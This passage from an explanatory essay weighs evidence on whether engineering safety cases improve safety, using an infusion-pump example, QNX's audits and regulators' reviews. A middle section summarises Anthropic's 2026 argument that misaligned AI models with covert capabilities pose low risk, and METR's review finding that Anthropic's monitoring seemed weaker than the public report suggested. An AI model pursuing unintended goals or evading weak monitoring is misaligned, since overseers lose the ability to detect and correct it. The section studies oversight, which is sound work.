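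| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | A hospital reports that a pump ran too fast and did not stop in time |
| Undermining | The evidence | The bench's speed gauge read too high, so some of the 500 runs were not really overspeeds |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The tested pumps were all new, and dirt may stop an older pump's sensor from working |

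The engineers would need to address each of these doubts differently. They might examine the hospital's pump and discover that it was another company's model. They could recalibrate the gauge and repeat the tests. To remove the doubt about dirt, they could test sensors from pumps that had spent four years on the wards.

Eliminative argumentation, which grew out of this work, builds a case by removing defeaters one by one. Goodenough and colleagues proposed measuring confidence by how many defeaters engineers have identified and eliminated. By this measure, an engineer who lists ten easy defeaters and eliminates them all will look better than one who raises a single serious defeater and cannot eliminate it. Confirmation bias could therefore still affect which defeaters engineers choose to list.

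Assurance 2.0, a more recent method, keeps the positive argument and attaches doubts to it. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) say that developers should deliberately raise doubts and investigate them vigorously to guard against confirmation bias. A doubt can begin as vaguely as "I think there is something wrong here". Until someone investigates the doubt, the software treats that part of the argument, and therefore the top claim, as unsupported, so the case cannot count as complete.

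Suppose a reviewer of the pump raises the doubt about dirty sensors. If tests on used sensors reveal failures, the defeater is sustained, and the maker has to either change the argument and probably the pump, or explicitly accept the risk if it is small enough to tolerate. If the used sensors work, the engineers have refuted the defeater and can leave it in the diagram with the test results, so that a later assessor with the same worry can see the answer. Eliminative argumentation would instead start from the ways the pump could be unsafe and argue that none of them holds. The Assurance 2.0 software supports both approaches.

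Bloomfield and colleagues explain how to record and assess defeaters, but leave the systematic search for them to separate work. The search matters more for Leveson's objection, because a team that has no doubts will have none to record in the diagram.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, also lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice, and seeks a remedy in a better process for producing safety cases rather than in new notations and tools. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the notation people use influences the structure of their argument. Chris Hobbs, an engineer at BlackBerry QNX, later cited it as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias. But a difference in structure would not by itself show that GSN users overlook more hazards.

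### Six accepted safety cases and a seventh

The most informative account of arguing from doubt in practice is *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019). Hobbs's company makes an operating system for safety-critical products, and Hobbs reports that it prepared assurance cases for this system in 2010 and each year from 2012 to 2016. All six satisfied the auditors who issued the system's safety certificates.

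Each time, the company had written the argument twice. It wrote one version in GSN because auditors expected it, and built a Bayesian belief network, which represents doubt as probabilities, to convince its own safety engineers. For the 2018 certificate it dropped the network and used GSN with eliminative argumentation, which required engineers to record every doubt about the system's safety and try to eliminate it.

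The new case uncovered more than twenty problems that the earlier ones had missed, in the company's procedures and in the software's design and implementation. The company fixed the trivial ones immediately. For those that would take longer to fix, it sent thirteen concession requests to the certification body, TÜV Rheinland. In a concession request, a company admits that it is not fully following part of a standard and sets out a plan to correct this.

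One problem concerned static analysis, in which software checks program code for errors without running it. Programmers had to publish the results whenever they submitted code for review. In earlier years, the team preparing the safety case had asked programmers whether they were doing this. They said yes, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews indicated the same. In 2018 the team instead asked programmers to recall times when somebody had skipped this step. Some replied that programmers did not always publish new results when they resubmitted code after a reviewer had asked for changes. Those who reported this had been concerned about it for some time but had not thought it serious enough to raise.

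The company found two other problems by doubting things it had previously accepted. It regularly sent customers a list of bugs that might affect safety, but not always on schedule. It also tested the core of the operating system by deliberately introducing faults, and the engineers could not rule out that these faults differed from the random errors that occur in real use. Hobbs says that audits could have found all of these problems without the new method, but had not.

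This is a before-and-after comparison at one company, and Hobbs was describing a method he favoured. The 2018 team had six earlier cases to learn from, and simply looking again with a new method might have revealed problems. Some of the problems may have arisen after 2016. Hobbs doesn't report how many hours each case took or how many doubts the engineers raised, although he says they eliminated most of the doubts. He also doesn't show that any of the problems had harmed anyone, so his statement that the product became safer is plausible but unproven.

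The static analysis example is stronger evidence of confirmation bias, because some of the programmers already knew about the problem and mentioned it when someone asked for exceptions instead of confirmation. This supports Leveson's view that people who look for reassurance tend to find it, and that reviewers can accept the result. It also weakens her claim that a required process is not subject to the bias, since the missed problem was a failure to follow one. The company corrected the problem while still writing a safety case. A fairer test of the method would give the same system to two teams with equal time, ask only one of them to argue from doubt, and compare how many known faults each team found.

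### An outside review of an AI company's argument

AI developers have begun to let outsiders examine their safety arguments, which gives some recent evidence on whether reviewers adopt the author's view. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, is low. The argument has the structure of a safety case, with eight numbered claims, some divided into subclaims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern the training, the company's tests for misalignment and the safeguards that would limit the harm. The seventh claim, that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, serves the same purpose in the argument as the assumption that the pump's engineers had found every cause of an overdose.

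In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

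These reviewers judged the conclusion separately from the argument, a distinction Ladkin had drawn, so they did not simply adopt the author's reasoning. But their agreement is only as good as the evidence they saw. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they depended on what the company chose to include. That version contained examples missing from the public one, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company may have good reasons, including security, to withhold such examples, but public readers still get a more favourable picture as a result.

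Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to act as a real check, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. By Ferrell's standard, a single reviewer whose work the developer can veto is a weak safeguard, even if the developer does not use the veto.

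METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning on another risk, AI models automating research and development. In its review of that section of the February 2026 report, METR said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low. When reviewing the August report, METR had access to a private version and extensive other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

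## Do safety cases improve safety or only document it?

A safety case can be well reasoned and fair to the evidence and still not make the system any safer. Critics say many safety cases are like this. Several defenders of the method agree that bad cases are common, but they blame how companies and regulators use it.

### The compliance case

Tracy White, who found that a door release made a train more dangerous, says that engineers used to prescriptive regulation tend to argue in a safety case that "it's safe because we did x,y,z". The infusion pump's engineers could similarly argue that the pump is safe because they analysed its hazards, tested the overspeed sensor 500 times and ran a trial with 40 nurses.

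All of that is true, but it doesn't explain why those three steps are enough for this pump. A hazard analysis that missed the open clamp would support the argument as well as one that found it, because the argument requires only that the engineers did an analysis. The compliance case also relies on the unstated assumption that an overdose has only two credible causes, whereas the GSN version stated that assumption, so a reviewer could challenge it.

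White does not object to the steps themselves. He expects a good safety case to use many of the same standards and procedures, and to explain why they are sufficient and appropriate for the project. Kelly's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003) describes Europe's move away from prescriptive regulation as a shift of responsibility to developers and operators, but a compliance case returns that responsibility to whoever wrote the list of steps.

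### How a safety case becomes paperwork

In 2006 the RAF lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, and 14 servicemen died. The aircraft had a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave examined in the Nimrod review. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, reproduces his main criticisms in its guide for inspectors. Aircrew and maintenance staff knew most about the aircraft, but operators at its base did not know that the original safety case existed. Only one computer terminal, at the contractor BAE Systems, gave full access to it. Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases in general, saying that outside consultants wrote many of them without ever having seen the type of aircraft, and that auditors tended to check the process rather than the substance.

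Haddon-Cave recommended a 2008 article by Tim Kelly of the University of York, "Are Safety Cases Working?", which describes seven traps. The table gives an invented example of each for the infusion pump.

| Kelly's trap | What goes wrong | Example for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Apologetic safety case | The author explains away a fault to avoid a redesign | "The sensor sometimes reacts late, but a nurse would notice" |
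| Document-centric view | The author aims to produce a document rather than a compelling argument | The maker considers the job done once the regulator has the file |
| Approximation to the truth | A simple claim hides awkward details | A box says that the engineers have controlled every hazard, but their log lists three unresolved ones |
| Prescriptive safety case | Routine detail takes the place of an argument | The maker reuses the case for its previous pump and changes the model number |
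| Shelf-ware | Nobody consults the case again | A hospital buys different tubing and nobody checks whether the argument still holds |
| Imbalance of skills | The company can write a case but has nobody able to challenge it | The only reviewer has never worked on a ward |
| Illusion of pictures | An impressive diagram makes people overconfident | The diagram covers a wall, and the doubtful assumption is one small oval |

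Kelly called the document-centric view the biggest trap. His criticism is credible partly because he did much of the early work on structured safety arguments and had little reason to exaggerate their failures. But his list of traps doesn't show how common they are, and neither does Haddon-Cave's review, which began with a safety case that had failed.

ONR's list of common problems comes from a wider range of cases. It has seen operators make a decision first and argue afterwards that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. It has also seen cases that describe a plant as designed rather than as built, or leave unsolved problems to a future action plan. It adds that expert judgement usually supports the claim that no further work or investment is needed. British nuclear operators have decades of practice, so inexperience does not fully explain these faults. But ONR's inspectors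 noticed them, so at least some regulators look beyond whether the paperwork is complete.

The pattern extends beyond aircraft and reactors. Sujan, Habli and colleagues reviewed practice in six British industries in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016). In the car industry, many documented cases concentrated on the development process, and the worst were bulky files that did little more than meet the letter of the international standard. In the petrochemical industry, they saw a danger that a company would pay a consultancy for a standard report without its own staff reviewing the plant's risks. In defence, they found both good and bad examples.

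Andrew Rae, who proposed experiments on reviewers' bias, thought that safety cases should be at least as good as prescriptive regulation if people do them properly. Even under prescription, somebody has to ask whether the rules suit the system, and a safety case provides a place to ask it. But he was not convinced that any industry, except possibly rail, consistently does them properly. He compared the method to a car that is very safe below 40 miles an hour but that everyone drives at 50. At some point, he wrote, he would have to stop calling it a safe car. His comparison is fair if misuse is as widespread as he suspected, because a regulator has to choose between methods based on how companies will actually use them.

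### The case for detailed standards

Some engineers think the remedy is more prescriptive standards. In *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases*, Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues (2010) take civil engineering as their model. A Canadian standard for concrete buildings prescribes how to calculate the forces on a footing and which simplifying assumptions are acceptable. For certain thin structures, it requires concrete with a specified compressive strength of at least 20 megapascals after 28 days. An inspector can measure a sample's strength by crushing it, so two inspectors should reach the same answer. The two reviewers in the 2006 study of fallacies had no such measurement to settle their differences.

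Maibaum and colleagues want regulators to certify the product, and they regard the process that produced it as irrelevant to certification, so a standard of this type would not bring back the compliance case. A pump standard, for example, might limit how much drug can flow while the door is open, and a regulator could measure the flow. The maker would not have to justify the limit, because the experts who wrote the standard would already have tested it and the reasons for it would be in the research behind the standard.

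Maibaum and colleagues also worry that if every developer chooses its own form of argument, a regulator who reviews a hundred safety cases may see a hundred different kinds of evidence and never become expert in any of them. They say templates might help, but probably not enough. They add that safety cases were not designed to balance safety against effectiveness, which matters for medical devices because a pump that does not start cannot give an overdose but is useless for treatment.

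Their proposal works best for what they call normal design, in which engineers use established methods and measurements. It helps less with radical design, in which part of the technology is untried. For example, a limit on flow through an open door does not apply to a new wearable pump that has no door. Maibaum and colleagues also concede that software engineers have few accepted measures of a product's quality and little experimental support for their standards. The detailed standards that Maibaum and colleagues want therefore do not exist yet for much software. They still like safety cases as a way of organising an argument, and object mainly to letting developers choose what to argue and how.

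### Expertise and staff

Besides confirmation bias, Leveson gives three reasons for rejecting safety cases as the basis of American regulation. One is that no regulator can be expert in every argument and method of analysis that a developer might choose. A European regulator told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand, so they relied on developers' calculations of the probability of failure. When she asked how they could tell whether the calculations were reasonable if they did not understand the designs, he had no answer.

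The regulator described in that conversation had stopped checking, which could happen under any regime. The complexity of these systems would also make good prescriptive rules hard to write. But Leveson is right that leaving the choice of argument open adds to the work. A regulator can narrow the choice, as ONR does by publishing detailed principles for what a nuclear safety case should contain. In many of the other industries that Sujan and colleagues studied, the criteria for accepting a case were poorly defined.

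Her next reason is staffing, and here she gives figures for offshore oil and gas as of 2014.

| Country | Staff who inspect or audit | Offshore installations | Installations per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | About 100 | 105 | About 1 |
| United States | About 60 | 3,500 | About 58 |

Leveson says Britain had about as many inspectors as rigs. The United States would have needed roughly 3,300 inspectors to match Norway's ratio. She doubts that it could hire that many, especially since the Norwegian inspectors all had a master's degree or equivalent training. She predicts that safety cases would leave American agencies without adequate oversight.

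These figures count a small installation the same as a large one, so they may overstate the gap in workload. They also show how many people each country employed, not how many a safety case regime needs. An American inspector had 58 installations and about 250 working days a year, which left a little over four days for each installation, including travel and paperwork. That seems little time even for enforcing prescriptive rules. Leveson says that prescription requires fewer people, but not how many fewer. Still, a country without enough inspectors to challenge safety cases would be unwise to rely on them.

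Leveson and Wilkinson disagree about what industry wants from safety cases. Leveson reports that some American companies promote them to escape rigorous procedures and save money. Wilkinson replies that complying with the British offshore rules was neither cheap nor easy, and that those rules came from the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster rather than from industry pressure. Both accounts may be true, since American companies could hope for a lax regime even if Britain's is demanding.

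### Comparing accident rates

Leveson's remaining reason is that nobody has shown safety cases to be better than the alternatives. In her 2011 paper, she went further and said that some industries that had adopted them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source for this and that published North Sea data do not support it. But the data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case rules took effect, so they cannot show what difference the rules made.

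Leveson also points to industries that became very safe without safety cases, mainly civil aviation and SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports that the Navy lost a submarine every two to three years on average before 1963. The Navy then set up SUBSAFE, which the document calls "wildly successful". The document also reports that there were 18 airliner crashes in 1955, when far fewer people flew, and that major accidents are now extremely rare among about 10 million American flights a year.

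Wilkinson considers the submarines a poor comparison. One organisation runs a fleet with only a few classes of boat, which makes detailed rules possible. Offshore companies operate everything from drilling rigs to floating production vessels, and even platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment. This is a good reason not to copy SUBSAFE offshore, but it also implies that prescription can work very well for a uniform fleet. Civil aviation is a harder example for him because it involves many airlines and several types of aircraft. The two examples show that an industry can become very safe without safety cases, but not that safety cases would have made it less safe.

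Supporters of safety cases have made similar comparisons in their favour. Martyn Thomas, a director of Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, said some foreign governments had seen Britain's good workplace safety record and wanted to investigate goal-based regulation. Leveson answered that Britain's record was exceptional at least a century before safety cases, and that wealth, politics and the mix of industries also affect a country's accident rate. Comparisons between aviation and oil are open to the same objection.

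Even within one industry, it is hard to separate the effect of safety cases from other causes. Safety cases came to British railways in the 1990s, at the same time as privatisation, which split the network among many companies. Serious train accidents per mile continued to decline throughout, according to a study cited by Sujan and colleagues, who think safety cases probably helped to maintain the trend despite the upheaval. But the decline had started earlier and might have continued without safety cases.

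Disasters are also so rare that accident records may not show whether safety cases prevent them. Suppose a country has 100 oil platforms, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, and that safety cases would halve the risk. Without safety cases, the chance of a decade with no disasters is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. With them, it is 0.9995 to the power of 1,000, or about 61 per cent. Neither a decade without disasters nor a single disaster would therefore be strong evidence of whether safety cases had worked, even though halving the risk is a large benefit.

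Researchers would normally measure something more common than major accidents, such as injuries that keep workers off the job. Wilkinson says this does not work because a company's record on everyday injuries does not correlate with how well it controls the hazards that cause explosions. A platform can have few falls and a badly maintained gas system. Rae considers it difficult even to establish which industry or country is safer, let alone why.

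### What reviews have found

Because accident figures are largely inconclusive, most of the evidence comes from the people who write and review safety cases. Wilkinson relies on a 2003 literature review of the British safety case rules by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some organisations had never examined their operations in such a structured way. Views on safety culture and communication were mixed but generally positive, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost.

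The finding about hazards matters most because it describes how writing a safety case could change a system. If the pump's engineers discovered the open clamp while preparing their argument, writing it would have done some good even if nobody read it again. But Vectra was reviewing perceived benefits, and companies may have mistaken their effort for an improvement in safety. A company that had never examined its hazards might also have gained as much from a rule that only required it to examine them.

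Later reviews are less encouraging. Sujan and colleagues report that a 2006 review of Britain's major accident rules, which require a type of safety case from high-risk chemical sites, found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents. A more favourable 2010 study of oil and gas in Australia and New Zealand suggested that people in the industry still accepted safety cases as the most effective approach, despite poor implementation. That is evidence of the method's reputation more than of its results. Sujan and colleagues conclude that industries adopted safety cases because stating the reasoning seemed obviously better than leaving it implicit. Two of the group, Habli and Kelly, develop safety case methods themselves, so they were not looking for reasons to dismiss the approach.

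Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, reach a similar verdict and call the empirical evidence for the method's value weak. They describe a 2017 report for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill as the main work on the question. It collected seven claims about assurance cases:

- They succeed where they are suitable.
- They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
- They allocate responsibility better.
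- They organise information better.
- They address modern certification challenges.
- They offer an efficient route to certification.
- They provide a practical way to establish due diligence.

None of these claims is about accidents. The last two are about what a developer gains from an assurance case, and a well-organised compliance case might satisfy both. The first is almost impossible to disprove, since a supporter can always say that a failed case was used where it was unsuitable. Habli and colleagues criticise the claims as too general to study easily, and note that Rinehart's group relied on interviews and on literature containing little systematic research.

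They do not conclude that safety cases are useless. Few safety methods have good evidence behind them, because the effects are hard to measure and companies rarely share data. But a safety case uses money and attention that could go to something else. The pump's maker, for example, might have to choose between spending a month on the argument and spending it watching nurses on the wards. Habli and colleagues therefore want to know whether safety cases do better than the alternatives, and in which circumstances.

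### A study that could tell

Habli and colleagues sketch a comparison for aircraft software. Engineers would use one or more of three approaches:

- a safety case with its argument set out in GSN
- a detailed hazard log, which is a table showing that every risk is low or tolerable
- the standard records that DO-178C requires, including a summary in ordinary prose

Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to see whether each approach improved engineers' understanding and control of how software failures contribute to hazards. They would then review safety reports from five years of operation to see whether software had caused fewer problems over time. If problems declined but the engineers' understanding had not changed, the safety case would probably not be the reason.

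The authors expect the answer to depend on the system. They hypothesize that a clearer and more rigorous argument might make very little difference to software that controls the wheel brakes on a piloted airliner, which engineers understand well, but might reduce problems with software that lets an unmanned aircraft taxi by itself. If both hypotheses proved correct, Maibaum and colleagues would be right about familiar products and Wilkinson about new ones. Habli and colleagues add that too much formality could make it harder for people to discuss the risks.

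The study would be expensive, and they doubt that managers would pay to assure the same system in several ways. Five years might also be too short for the braking software, because investigators rarely trace airliner incidents to faulty code. The early measurements of what engineers learned could therefore be the more useful part of the study.

Habli and colleagues consider case studies inside working companies more practical than experiments, though less conclusive. When BlackBerry QNX tried arguing from doubt, it listed the problems that its new safety case uncovered, and a case study could count such problems. However, QNX compared two ways of writing a safety case, and testing safety cases themselves would require a team that wrote none. An observer at the pump's maker could record each design change and whether the engineers made it because of the safety case or would have made it anyway.
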